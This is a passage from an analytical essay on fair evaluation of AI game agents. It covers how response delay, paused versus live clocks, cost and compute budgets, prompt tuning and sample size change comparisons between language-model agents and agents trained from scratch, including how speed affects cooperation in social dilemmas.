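In each round, Jev plays the ten development tasks of a game at normal speed. The teacher looks for mistakes in the recordings, goes back to saved moments, and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed. It then drafts instructions, has Jev try them at normal speed, and revises them based on the results. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's average on the ten validation tasks. In Mario, one lesson was to release the jump button before jumping again. In Snake, Jev learned to check the turn after the next one to avoid chasing food into a dead end.

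After two rounds, Jev's average on the test tasks had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The second round's instructions failed validation in Mario and Temple, so Jev kept the first round's instructions there.

The teacher and Jev both seem to need practice. After one round, the full method scored 19.35. It scored 14.14 when only the teacher practised, 13.07 when only Jev did, and 13.08 when the teacher just read the recordings and wrote advice. The last two are slightly below Jev's starting score. The variants had different amounts of practice, so some of the difference may come from the extra experience.

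Three other methods of improving an agent's instructions, with the same teacher and player, reached between 13.22 and 16.59. One of them, GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method that Gallego compared with policy synthesis, reached 14.52. The methods' fees were similar, but Pan and colleagues didn't match the number of games each method could use.

The instructions also helped other models, but unevenly. StartLux 4B rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.04 to 64.51. StartLux 27B improved from 16.62 to 20.43, although it got worse in Tetris and Temple. Its Snake score rose from 2.35 to 19.53, even though its typical reply had been slower than a tick. The Snake instructions cover when to turn as well as where, so an agent may be able to offset some of its delay by planning for it.

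Teaching counts toward $A$, the cost of adapting the agent, in the cost equation, and the agent doesn't call the teacher during play. The whole process cost $24.39, about as much as having GPT-6.1-sol itself play 48 tasks. A comparison at equal sample budgets would also have to count every game and every replayed moment the teacher used. Replaying requires a game that can return to a saved state, so the method may not work for a physical robot.

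Even after teaching, Jev averaged less in live play than the 28.3 it had scored untaught with the clock paused, and much less than GPT-6.1-sol's 43.9. Running the taught Jev with the clock paused would show whether the instructions mainly helped it cope with delay or mainly taught it the games.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) instead introduces AgileThinker, an agent that runs a quick reasoning process and a longer one at the same time during play. It was tested in versions of Freeway, Snake and Overcooked that don't pause, and it outperformed agents that used only one of the two processes as the games became harder and faster. Unlike teaching, this approach uses compute for slow reasoning throughout the game.

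### From StarCraft to newer models

An earlier test had shown that delay can completely erase a lead. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of twelve commercial video games, normally pauses StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army, while the model computes its next move. It also tested three models at normal speed against the game's built-in opponent. The table gives the percentage of games won.

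| Model | Time per step | Hard, paused | Hard, live | Easy, paused | Easy, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 s | 75 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 s | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 s | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Against the easy opponent, the three models were indistinguishable when the clock was paused, but only GPT-4o won at normal speed. It was not the fastest, so the outcome again depended on both speed and skill. Response times also depended on the harness, which has the model review its last action, make a plan and then choose an action at every step. A harness that made a single call per step would have been faster but might have played worse. The number of games was small, so these percentages are rough.

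Park and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 at normal speed. Even when the game paused for it, GPT-5 won only 25% of its games against the hard opponent, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at StarCraft.

The best recent evidence comes from other tasks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, tested twelve models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. No model completed more than 44% of the tasks in real time. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable, but it completed only 36% of them on all three attempts. Jev, which usually replied in under a second, completed 8% on all three.

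Pausing made as large a difference here as in Pan and colleagues' games. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of tasks with the clock paused, but with it live, Gemini completed 24% and Claude 14%. With the clock paused, more reasoning helped all six models that Tang and colleagues tested, but under time pressure it helped some and hurt others. A reasoning setting chosen in paused games may therefore be the wrong one for live games.

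Tang and colleagues also tested 27 people. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%, probably because people needed longer to read and understand unfamiliar rules. Slow replies are therefore less of a handicap when a task requires much reading and few quick reactions.

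### What an API's delay contains

When an experimenter uses a model through a company's API, the measured response time includes the model's computation plus network delay, time queued behind other customers' requests, and any retries after errors. The added delays depend on the provider, the connection and the time of day, so the same model could get a different live score a week later.

Timings from Pan and colleagues, which include network time, suggest this is a real problem. The researchers switched off DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's extended reasoning, so each reply should have taken a similar amount of work. Its median reply in Snake took 3.27 seconds, but one reply in twenty took at least 36.79 seconds. Such long waits are more likely to come from queues and retries than from extra reasoning.

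The harness can add delays too. Sending every screenshot and action through a central server slows the exchange, so *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) runs the agent's client on the same machine as the game and connects the two directly. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which tests language models in zero-sum games, caps how often its real-time agents act, partly to stay within API rate limits.

*OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated delay to remove most of this. It freezes the game during the call, reads the thinking time that the provider's server reports, runs the game for that long, and then applies the action. Time on the network doesn't count. Only four of the paper's models came with a usable report of thinking time. It leaves out the rest because their timings also included queues, network transfer and retries.

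The test used three single-player games. In MonsterShoot, the player hunts and shoots monsters. In LastStand, the player has to stay on a platform whose tiles turn red and fall away. In SoloCraft, the player collects, prepares and delivers items before time runs out. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | MonsterShoot, paused | MonsterShoot, delayed | LastStand, paused | LastStand, delayed | SoloCraft, paused | SoloCraft, delayed |
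|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.464 | 0.056 | 0.416 | 0.324 | 0.252 | 0.052 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.362 | 0.180 | 0.147 | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.326 | 0.138 | 0.148 | 0.253 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.166 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.124 | 0.072 |

GPT-5.5 leads in all three games when they are paused. With simulated delay, it drops to third in SoloCraft and to last in MonsterShoot, where aiming at moving targets requires timely actions. The ranking can therefore reverse even without network delay.

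SoloCraft shows a second way in which thinking time lowers scores, by leaving the agent time for fewer actions. GPT-5.5 took 43 actions per game when the clock was paused and only 8 with the delay, while its score per action hardly changed (0.0059 and 0.0065).

In LastStand, three of the four models scored higher with the delay, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 0.010. The best strategy is to stand still until the tile underfoot turns red, so an agent that acts less often has fewer chances to walk off the edge. But each model played only five games, and scores varied a lot between games, so the gains may be due to chance.

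A server's own figure still depends on the provider's hardware and on how many customers share it. Tang and colleagues remove that influence as well by charging for tokens instead of seconds. If a model generates $n$ tokens before acting, the game advances by

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 64 \text{ tokens per second.}$$

At this rate, 3,000 tokens of reasoning take 47 seconds of game time on any hardware. Under this clock, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 34%. Both did better than with the live clock but remained far below the 70% they each completed when the game paused, so slow servers can't explain most of the loss.

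Measuring delay by counting tokens would give a scratch-trained agent a delay of zero, because its small network generates no tokens. That is nearly correct for a network that needs two milliseconds to act, but not for one that searches through possible moves first. Measuring thinking time directly treats language-model and scratch-trained agents alike, provided the experimenter reports the hardware.

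### When to pause the game

Pausing is right for games that wait for each player to move. Hanabi is played in turns, so the models' delays in Ramesh and colleagues' study, however long, didn't distort their scores. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) makes the same point about coding and most computer use, where nothing changes until the agent acts.

Delay also does little harm when each decision stands for much longer than the model takes to reply. A language model that sets a plan once per episode can finish before the episode begins, and ten seconds of thought make little difference to a choice that will stand for ten minutes. The harm depends on action age relative to how long the chosen action remains a good one, which was less than a second in the Snake example but can be most of a game in LastStand.

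The third case concerns only judgement. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model recognises that someone has to clean the river should give it time to answer, because a failure with the clock running could mean that it didn't understand or that it replied too late. Lin and colleagues had a related reason for using paused games in their main results, which was that variable network delays have nothing to do with a model's ability. A high score in a paused game supports the claim that the model can pick good actions, but not that it could play the same game at normal speed.

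Pausing is also the default for Clean Up and Commons Harvest because both games define their rules in steps, not seconds. An experimenter who wants to run them live has to choose how long a step lasts, and that choice could determine the ranking. If GPT-6.1-sol took as long per reply as it did in RealtimeBench, it would easily keep up at one step every 30 seconds, but at ten steps per second it would miss about 190 steps while working out each move. The step length should therefore be based on the situation the game is meant to represent. If there isn't one, the experimenter can run the game at several speeds and report where the ranking changes.

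## How does unequal speed change a social dilemma?

The length of a step also determines how long a fast agent can exploit a slow one. In the single-player games above, delay only lowered the slow agent's score, but in a social dilemma it can also change how much the other player gains by acting selfishly, because self-interested players often cooperate only while they expect others to respond to a betrayal.

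### A condition for cooperation

Suppose two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing an action at every step. Each earns $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect, and a lone defector earns $T$, with $T > R > P$. Each payoff is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff one step earlier. This discount factor $\delta$ can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another step.

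Both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. If a player's partner needs $d$ steps to respond, a betrayal earns $T$ for $d$ steps and $P$ from then on. Cooperating forever is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{T(1-\delta^d) + P\,\delta^d}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta^d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With $d = 1$, this is the textbook condition for a partner who responds on the next step. A larger $d$ makes the left side smaller, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain.

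For example, let $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $\delta = 0.99$. The right side is then 0.5. Since $0.99^{68}$ is about 0.505 and $0.99^{69}$ is just under 0.5, cooperation holds up to a delay of 68 steps. In the games of Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per reply and Jev about half a second. At four steps a second, GPT-6.1-sol's reply comes 76 steps late and Jev's about 3. Betraying GPT-6.1-sol earns a discounted average of 3.14 points per step, slightly more than the 3 from cooperating, while betraying Jev earns only 1.12. Jev would therefore gain from betrayal and GPT-6.1-sol would lose. If GPT-6.1-sol predicted this, it would have little reason to cooperate either.

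This is an illustration, and neither model has played this game. The result also depends heavily on how long the players expect to interact. If $\delta$ is the chance that the game continues after each step, then at $\delta = 0.99$ the game lasts 100 steps on average, or 25 seconds, so a 19-second reply takes up most of it. At $\delta = 0.999$, the average game is ten times as long, cooperation survives delays of up to 692 steps (almost three minutes), and both models reply fast enough to sustain it.

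The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **When the agent looks.** If the betrayal comes just after GPT-6.1-sol has observed the game, the reply already under way will ignore it. The response then comes one reply later, up to 38 seconds after the betrayal.
- **Other strategies.** Players may forgive, or may betray briefly and return to cooperation before a slow partner notices.
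- **The order of moves.** In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025), players take turns instead of choosing together. This hinders cooperation, although changes in the environment that penalise defection can offset the harm.
- **Larger groups.** *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022) simulates groups that fine defectors. When the fine arrived five rounds late, defectors became more common.
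- **Unequal payoffs.** *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies sequential social dilemmas in which some agents have different actions or rewards, and may gain more from defecting than others do.
- **Lasting damage.** In Commons Harvest, a fast agent could strip a patch before a slow one responded, and no later punishment would make the apples grow back.

### What happens when people have to wait

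The best laboratory evidence on response speed comes from people. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play Prisoner's Dilemmas lasting 60 seconds. In one version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked. In another, the 60 seconds were divided into eight parts, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each part. In a third, they made a single choice. Mutual cooperation earned 10 points, and a player who cooperated while the other defected earned nothing. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent cooperating, once they had some experience.

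| Payoff for betrayal | Payoff for mutual defection | Switch at any time | Eight parts | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

When players could switch freely, the median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds, so defecting gained very little. In almost half of the cases, a player's period contained no break from mutual cooperation, and in another 30% it contained one, typically in the last three seconds. One player repeatedly defected for an instant and switched back before the partner could respond, earning a fraction of a penny each time, until the partner defected too. Such a player could profit from each defection for much longer against a language model that takes 19 seconds to reply.

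Friedman and Oprea then varied the delay by dividing the period into between 2 and 60 parts, with payoffs of 18 for betrayal and 4 for mutual defection. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the delay grew. It was close to the level reached with free switching when the period had 60 parts, but players never established cooperation when it had four parts of 15 seconds each.

These results need a different explanation from the condition above, because everyone knew when the game would end. In theory, a known ending should destroy cooperation, since each player wants to defect just before the other does. Friedman and Oprea argue that fast responses make this race unimportant. If $\tau$ is the response time as a fraction of the period, a player who simply keeps cooperating until the other defects loses at most

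$$(x + y - 10)\,\tau$$

points compared with the best possible timing, where $x$ is the payoff for betrayal and $y$ the payoff for mutual defection. With $x = 18$ and $y = 4$, that is 0.12 points when players respond in 0.6 seconds, but 3 points when they need 15 seconds. People may ignore the first loss but not the second. The same reasoning, with some assumptions about when players defect, gives a predicted cooperation rate of

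$$1 - \sqrt{2}\,\frac{x}{10-y}\,\tau,$$

which reaches zero at a delay of about 14 seconds for these payoffs and matches the observed rates closely.

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011) reproduced the high cooperation with different payoffs and with players who never met the same partner twice. They also tested random endings, which are closer to a discount factor. In games averaging 60 seconds, random and fixed endings produced similar levels of cooperation. In 20-second games, cooperation was higher when players knew the ending. With experience, players facing a fixed ending defected later, whereas the theory of a race to defect predicts that they would defect earlier. Groups may benefit less from speed. Bigoni and colleagues mention a four-person experiment by Charness, Friedman and Oprea in which continuous play raised cooperation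 somewhat less.

In all of these experiments, both players faced the same limits on how quickly they could respond. The results support the idea that slow responses weaken cooperation, but they don't show how a fast player affects a slow one.

### Delayed language models in the same dilemma

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) ran a similar game with language models, using the payoffs from the worked example. Two copies of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 could change their action every second for 60 seconds. Each change took effect and became visible to the other player after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The researchers mentioned the delay in the prompt and told each model to maximise its own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

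Mutual cooperation fell sharply when the delay was 5 or 10 seconds, and one agent took the lack of retaliation as patience and chose to defect. Cooperation partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that moderate delays set off chains of exploitation and retaliation, while long delays give such chains fewer chances to form. A simple simulated player produced the same U-shaped curve. It usually copied its partner's last move, but when it didn't, it was more likely to defect the longer the delay.

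The recovery is weak evidence that long delays are safe. Nishimoto and colleagues measured cooperation over the last 20 seconds of each game. With a 20-second delay, choices made in that time took effect only after the game ended, so the measured behaviour reflects choices made between 20 and 40 seconds into the game, when the agents had seen only the effects of each other's earliest moves. The chains might have resumed in a longer game. The researchers also ran only ten games per condition and gave every agent a highly agreeable personality, which made them quick to forgive.

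Both players had the same delay here too. None of these studies pairs a fast player with a slow one in a social dilemma, so the asymmetry in the worked example is still untested.

### Cooperation and competition in shooting games

The shooting game ROAR is not a social dilemma, but it shows how delay affects scores when several agents act at once. In its cooperative level, four copies of a model collect coins for a shared score while turrets fire at them. In its competitive level, four different models fight to be the last survivor. Wang and colleagues ran both levels with the clock paused and again with it live. The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with the live clock at four steps a second.

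| Model | Median reply | Cooperative, paused | Cooperative, live | Competitive, paused | Competitive, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

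Delay hurt performance much more in the cooperative level. Gemini lost over four-fifths of its score there but less than a fifth in the competitive level, where it still came first despite being the slowest. Its strongest rival was slow too, and the fast models were weak. The small gains of the last three models probably reflect weaker opposition, because in a separate tournament a random player also improved, from 0.09 to 0.11, when the clock ran.

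A simple scripted bot that responds almost instantly scored about a third of the available points in the cooperative level, whether or not the game paused. Gemini scored more than twice as much as the bot when the game paused and far less than the bot when it ran live. The bot is not a trained network, but it responds at least as quickly as one.

Having one model control all four players raised Gemini's cooperative score when the game paused, because the model had information about everything and could plan for the whole team. But the median reply time rose from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds, and the benefit disappeared when the game ran at 25 steps a second. The delay from slower replies can therefore outweigh the gain from better coordination.

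In ROAR's clearest test of unequal speed, Wang and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model play against the bots and delayed each of its replies by up to three seconds. Its competitive score fell from 0.38 to 0.16, the average number of opponents it defeated fell from 0.63 to zero, and the share of steps on which it had a new action ready fell from 74% to 8%. Since nothing else changed, the delay must have caused these declines.

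### When both sides are slow

*OmniGameArena* tests two language models, both slow, in MidlineClash, a game in which two players race to gather resources and fill orders. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten games when the clock paused. With simulated delay, GPT-5.5 won five, lost three and drew two, and the average score per player fell from 0.121 to 0.016. Players completed about 18 actions per game instead of 42, so a single lucky delivery could decide the result.

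Lin and colleagues conclude that delay in symmetric contests mostly narrows margins without changing who is better, because both sides face the same delay. But GPT-5.5 needed about 16 seconds to think per action, and the other models needed 4 to 7. Although the same rule applied to both sides, their delays were equal only if each round waited for the slower player. If it didn't, GPT-5.5 stayed ahead despite a considerable handicap. Ten games are too few to measure the size of its remaining advantage.

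Delay also removed most of GPT-5.5's lead in SharedFloor, where two copies of a model fill orders together. Its team score fell from 0.368 to 0.048, level with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.152 without delay. The GPT-5.5 team completed 14 actions instead of 84 but still scored more per action than any other team.

### Slowing machines to human speed

Earlier game-playing systems had the opposite problem. They were small networks that reacted faster than their human opponents, so their developers slowed them down. DeepMind trained a version of its Capture the Flag agents, which played a team game in a three-dimensional maze, with a delay of about a quarter of a second, and it still beat strong human players in most games. In 2018, OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its system for the team game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no visible change in how it played.

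AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, drew the most criticism. When it beat two professional players in matches shown in January 2019, it took about 350 milliseconds to respond and made fewer actions per minute on average than they did. Critics replied that the average was misleading because in battles AlphaStar acted in short bursts far faster than a person could with the same precision. It could also see every visible part of the map without moving a camera. DeepMind later gave it a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds.

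The same objection applies to matching a small network with a language model. Giving both the same average delay doesn't make them equal if the network can still act on every step while it waits for observations. A network with a 19-second delay could send 76 separate actions in the time a language model sends one. A fair comparison would need to match how often each agent acts as well as how old its information is.

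### Equal delay or natural speed?

An experimenter can equalise speed by slowing either the game or the faster agent, but the two methods produce different dilemmas. In the worked example, slowing the game until both agents reply within one step makes $d = 1$ for each, and each then does better by cooperating. If the experimenter instead keeps the game running at four steps a second and makes the network wait as long as the language model, both have a delay of 76 steps, and each gains by betraying the other.

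Slowing the game is better for testing whether an agent is willing to cooperate, because neither agent can then profit merely from the other's slowness. If the claim is about agents that will share a real environment, each should run at its own pace, because speed is part of what is being compared. The token-based clock of Tang and colleagues is a compromise that counts reasoning but not server delays.

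An experimenter could measure the effect of speed itself by following the ROAR test and running the same network at several delays against the same partners. The network would need retraining at each delay, because one trained only with fast partners might never have learned that betraying a slow partner increases its reward. It would then look more cooperative than it would be after practice with slow partners.

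Unequal speed also makes cooperation harder to measure. If the harness repeats the last action while a reply is pending, GPT-6.1-sol would keep cooperating for at least 76 steps after a betrayal. A simple count of actions would record those steps as cooperation, although the model had not yet been able to respond. Counting only the decisions an agent makes after it has seen the betrayal avoids this error.

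## Which comparison answers which question?

Whether to slow the game or the faster agent depended on what the experimenter wanted to claim. The same is true of how to match samples, computation and money. The table lists five common questions with designs that can answer them.

| Question | Hold equal | Let vary | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does pretraining change how agents learn together? | Network, learning rule, observations, reward, partners and environment steps | Only the starting weights | Pretraining did or did not change what this network learned in this game. A small network might still beat both copies. |
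| Which agent adapts faster to an unfamiliar game? | Environment steps in the new game, what the agents know of its rules, partners, and a paused clock | Earlier training, way of learning, computation | One agent gets more out of those steps. It may have needed far more data beforehand. |
| Which agent is cheaper to deploy now? | Required score, number of decisions, speed of the game | Type of agent and everything already spent on it | One agent is cheaper at that volume and at that date's prices. |
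| Which agent uses total compute better? | Total FLOP, including tuning, failed runs and a stated share of pretraining | Environment steps, and the split between training and play | One agent scores higher for that total, under that rule for sharing pretraining. |
| Which agent reaches the higher score with no limit? | Version of the game, goal, partners and scoring rules | Every budget, until more of it stops helping | One agent is the best player so far. Nothing follows about efficiency. |

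To measure the effect of pretraining, an experimenter needs the same-network control, because a language model and an IPPO agent also differ in size, observations and learning rule. Those differences are acceptable when comparing how well the two agents adapt to new rules, but the experimenter should hide the rules from both, because a prompt explaining them would give the language model a head start.

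Performance with "no limit" is hard to measure in practice because scores can keep rising with more attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on its first attempt, but over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Experimenters can usually report only the best score so far.

### Can any single budget be fair?

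*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) argues that no single number measures the resources a system of language models uses, and counts six separately: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, latency, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. If one system uses fewer tokens and another finishes sooner, these counts alone don't determine which used less overall. A comparison with agents trained from scratch would also need to count pretraining compute, training compute, and environment steps.

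This is a good argument that no budget is fair for every purpose. A fair test of a narrower question is still possible, such as which agent scores higher after 2,000 steps in a new game, but it would be a mistake to report the result as a general verdict.

Another response is to plot score against cost and let readers choose their own budget. Kapoor and colleagues proposed this for language-model agents after re-testing three elaborate ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Those agents debug their code, search through alternatives or reflect on their mistakes. The researchers also tested simpler methods. One of these, warming, retries the same model up to five times when its code fails the example tests, making its answers slightly more random each time. Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the three elaborate agents cost over 50% more than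 warming, and the third cost over 50 times more.

On such a plot, an agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is better on both score and cost. Straight lines join neighbouring agents on the frontier, because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. In a social dilemma, this works only if the user picks a whole team for each game, because agents mixed within a game change one another's results.

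As in the earlier cost equation, an agent has an initial cost and a cost that grows with use. In a question-answering test, Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts and cut GPT-3.5's cost per task by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. An agent trained from scratch has a much larger initial cost, so a frontier that includes both kinds of agent must be drawn for a stated number of decisions. Under the earlier estimates for Clean Up, excluding pretraining, the language model would be cheaper than the scratch-trained agent at 100 decisions and more expensive at a million.

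The same group later applied the idea on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one benchmark. Raising the reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The harness also affected cost. On one web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and harness cost $171 and $1,577 but differed by only two percentage points in accuracy.

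### What a frontier leaves undecided

Plotting a frontier requires a cost for every agent, but 12 of the 18 models that Ramesh and colleagues list in their Hanabi study have no published size, so outsiders can't place them on a FLOP axis. Models with about the same number of active parameters can also differ in price. According to *AI Agents That Matter*, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B in June 2024.

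Price changes can also shift the frontier when the agents stay the same. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. The 2024 paper recommends publishing token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost, but this works only while the model stays the same. The leaderboard's researchers found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and keep the old name. A saved policy network avoids this problem because its weights don't change.

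The choice of axis matters most. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the axis was tokens, but in only one when it was dollars. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots separate frontiers for cost and time, and lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the efficient systems for time but not for cost. The leaderboard has no frontier for time because providers' rate limits distorted the timings of its many parallel runs.

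The choice of axis can decide the result before any agent is tested. A language model that has never practised in the environment has used zero environment steps, which no trained network can match. But a small trained network uses far less compute per decision than any language model. If both axes count, both agents are on the Pareto frontier, and with nine axes almost every agent would be. Someone still has to decide which resources matter for the question being asked.

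The cost should also reflect how people will use the agent. In NovelQA, a test about novels, a model reads a book once and answers all the questions together. Kapoor and colleagues found that looking up relevant passages cost half as much as reading the whole book this way, but over 20 times less when the questions came one at a time. Clean Up has a similar problem. Running thousands of copies in parallel makes each decision very cheap, but a single live game has no other copies to share the chip with.

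### Tuning effort

The costs on these plots usually cover the finished agent but not the search for good settings. Reinforcement learners can depend heavily on that search. When Yu and colleagues split each batch of StarCraft experience into four parts instead of training on it whole, MAPPO failed on every map they selected. For a fair comparison, they re-implemented two rival algorithms and searched an equally large grid of settings for each. They took the other rivals' scores, including those in Hanabi, from earlier papers, so tuning was not matched in those comparisons.

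Prompt revisions can matter as much. Ramesh and colleagues tried several prompts with Grok-3-mini in five-player Hanabi, playing the same deck ten times with each. The average score rose from 12.2 with a minimal prompt to 16.1 with the Sherlock prompt, although one very poor game accounts for a quarter of that gain. The deck was also one of the ten they used to score most models. The Sherlock prompt lowered the average score of nearly every model that doesn't use extended reasoning, including a 4.1-point drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

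An experimenter can match the two searches by allowing each side the same number of candidates, which limits how much either side gains from luck. If eight candidates are equally good, the best-looking one will on average appear about 1.4 standard errors better than it is. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues' best reward setting had a standard deviation of 340 points between runs. With three runs per candidate, the winner of eight would look about 280 points too good, so it needs a fresh test. *PACE* simulated 20 designs with no real advantage, and a test that did not correct for the search found a false gain 24.6% of the time. A nested test, which keeps selection separate from scoring, did so 2.0% of the time.

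Two methods can test the same number of candidates but require very different amounts of effort. One IPPO candidate for Clean Up may need 3 × 10⁸ environment steps, while a prompt candidate may need a few thousand steps and an afternoon of a person reading transcripts. The experimenter should therefore log the environment steps, computation and working hours for both methods.

### Evaluation size

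Researchers often test language models on very few games because the models are expensive to run. Ramesh and colleagues played ten Hanabi games per team size with most models, and only five with the Qwen model they had trained, because the test decks could not include any from its training data. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, averaged each Hanabi score over 10,000 games.

If single games vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is 1.3 points for five games, 0.95 for ten and 0.03 for 10,000. The gap of about 11 points between Qwen and the long MAPPO runs is far too large to be due to luck, but the gaps between the best language models could be. With the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini trailed the leader by 0.5 points in two-player games and 0.2 in five-player games. Most of the models played the same ten decks, which removes some of the luck from those comparisons. Matching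 MAPPO's 10,000 games would take a language model at least 600,000 replies.

Playing more games can't make up for too few training runs. Yu and colleagues measured each network's score very precisely, but they averaged over as few as three runs, and the five-player IPPO scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 across runs.

Guo and colleagues used three seeds per game in OpenSocialJax. This gives only three independent results per game, because the trials within a seed share rules and notes, and the agents share a map. A 95% confidence interval from three results extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with about 0.7 from ten results.

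### A stronger opponent can remove a gain

*PACE* measures how much the baseline's budget matters in research on teams of language models. These teams often debate a question before answering it. Many papers compare the team with one answer from a single model, although five agents debating for three rounds make about 15 calls. A better control is to ask one model several times and take a majority vote.

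Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. Five of them allow a team to be compared with both a single answer and a vote among several answers, in 318 cases. The team beat the single answer in 123 of these cases, but in 53 of those it had no lead over the vote. In one study, the average accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for a debate among five agents and 74.7% for a vote among five answers. The vote used the debaters' first answers, so the teams would have done better on average, with less compute, if they had voted on those answers and skipped the discussion.

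The audit has two weaknesses. Only about 15 of the 53 leads that disappeared had been larger than chance would explain, and six of the nine studies came from researchers already sceptical of teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore also ran an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, debate reached 56.7% accuracy with about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 answers reached 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the vote used about 29% fewer tokens.

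When each agent held only part of the evidence, debate scored 18.2%, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used nearly the same number of tokens. But guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, and a single model that saw all the evidence scored 92.5%.

None of these experiments includes a scratch-trained agent, and a vote can't replace a team in Clean Up because each of the seven players needs its own action. But the paper's rule for interpreting results still applies. The experimenter first declares which resources count. To show an advantage, an agent has to beat an opponent that had at least as much of each resource. One opponent that had no more of any resource and did at least as well is enough to reject the advantage.

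Under this rule, MAPPO's two Hanabi results are consistent. Its short runs used more games than the trained Qwen and still lost, which supports the claim that Qwen is better at learning from few games, subject to the earlier caveats about o3's ratings and the scoring rules. Its long runs beat Qwen but used even more games, so they don't refute that claim.

Comparing total compute leads to a different conclusion. On the earlier estimates, four long MAPPO runs, one for each team size, would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on even one trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. If pretraining counts, MAPPO used less compute and scored higher, so Qwen has no advantage on this measure.

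### A protocol for one Clean Up study

This design measures how much training a team trained from scratch needs to match a team of language models, and which team is cheaper to run afterwards. It uses the SocialJax version of Clean Up, with seven agents and 1,000 steps per game. It can't show which kind of agent adapts faster to an unfamiliar game. Testing that would require hidden rules like those in OpenSocialJax.

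The scratch-trained agents use IPPO with two rewards: their own apples only, or their own apples plus the others' at half value. The language-model agents use one open-weight model of known size, with two instructions that match these rewards. A clean way to do this is to change a single item in the prompt, as Guo and colleagues did to make cooperators and defectors out of GPT-6-Luna. There are also three opponents that take little compute to run: a program that the same model writes using only what one agent can see, a hand-coded harvester that never cleans, and a hand-coded team that sends more cleaners as pollution rises. The score is always the number of apples collected.

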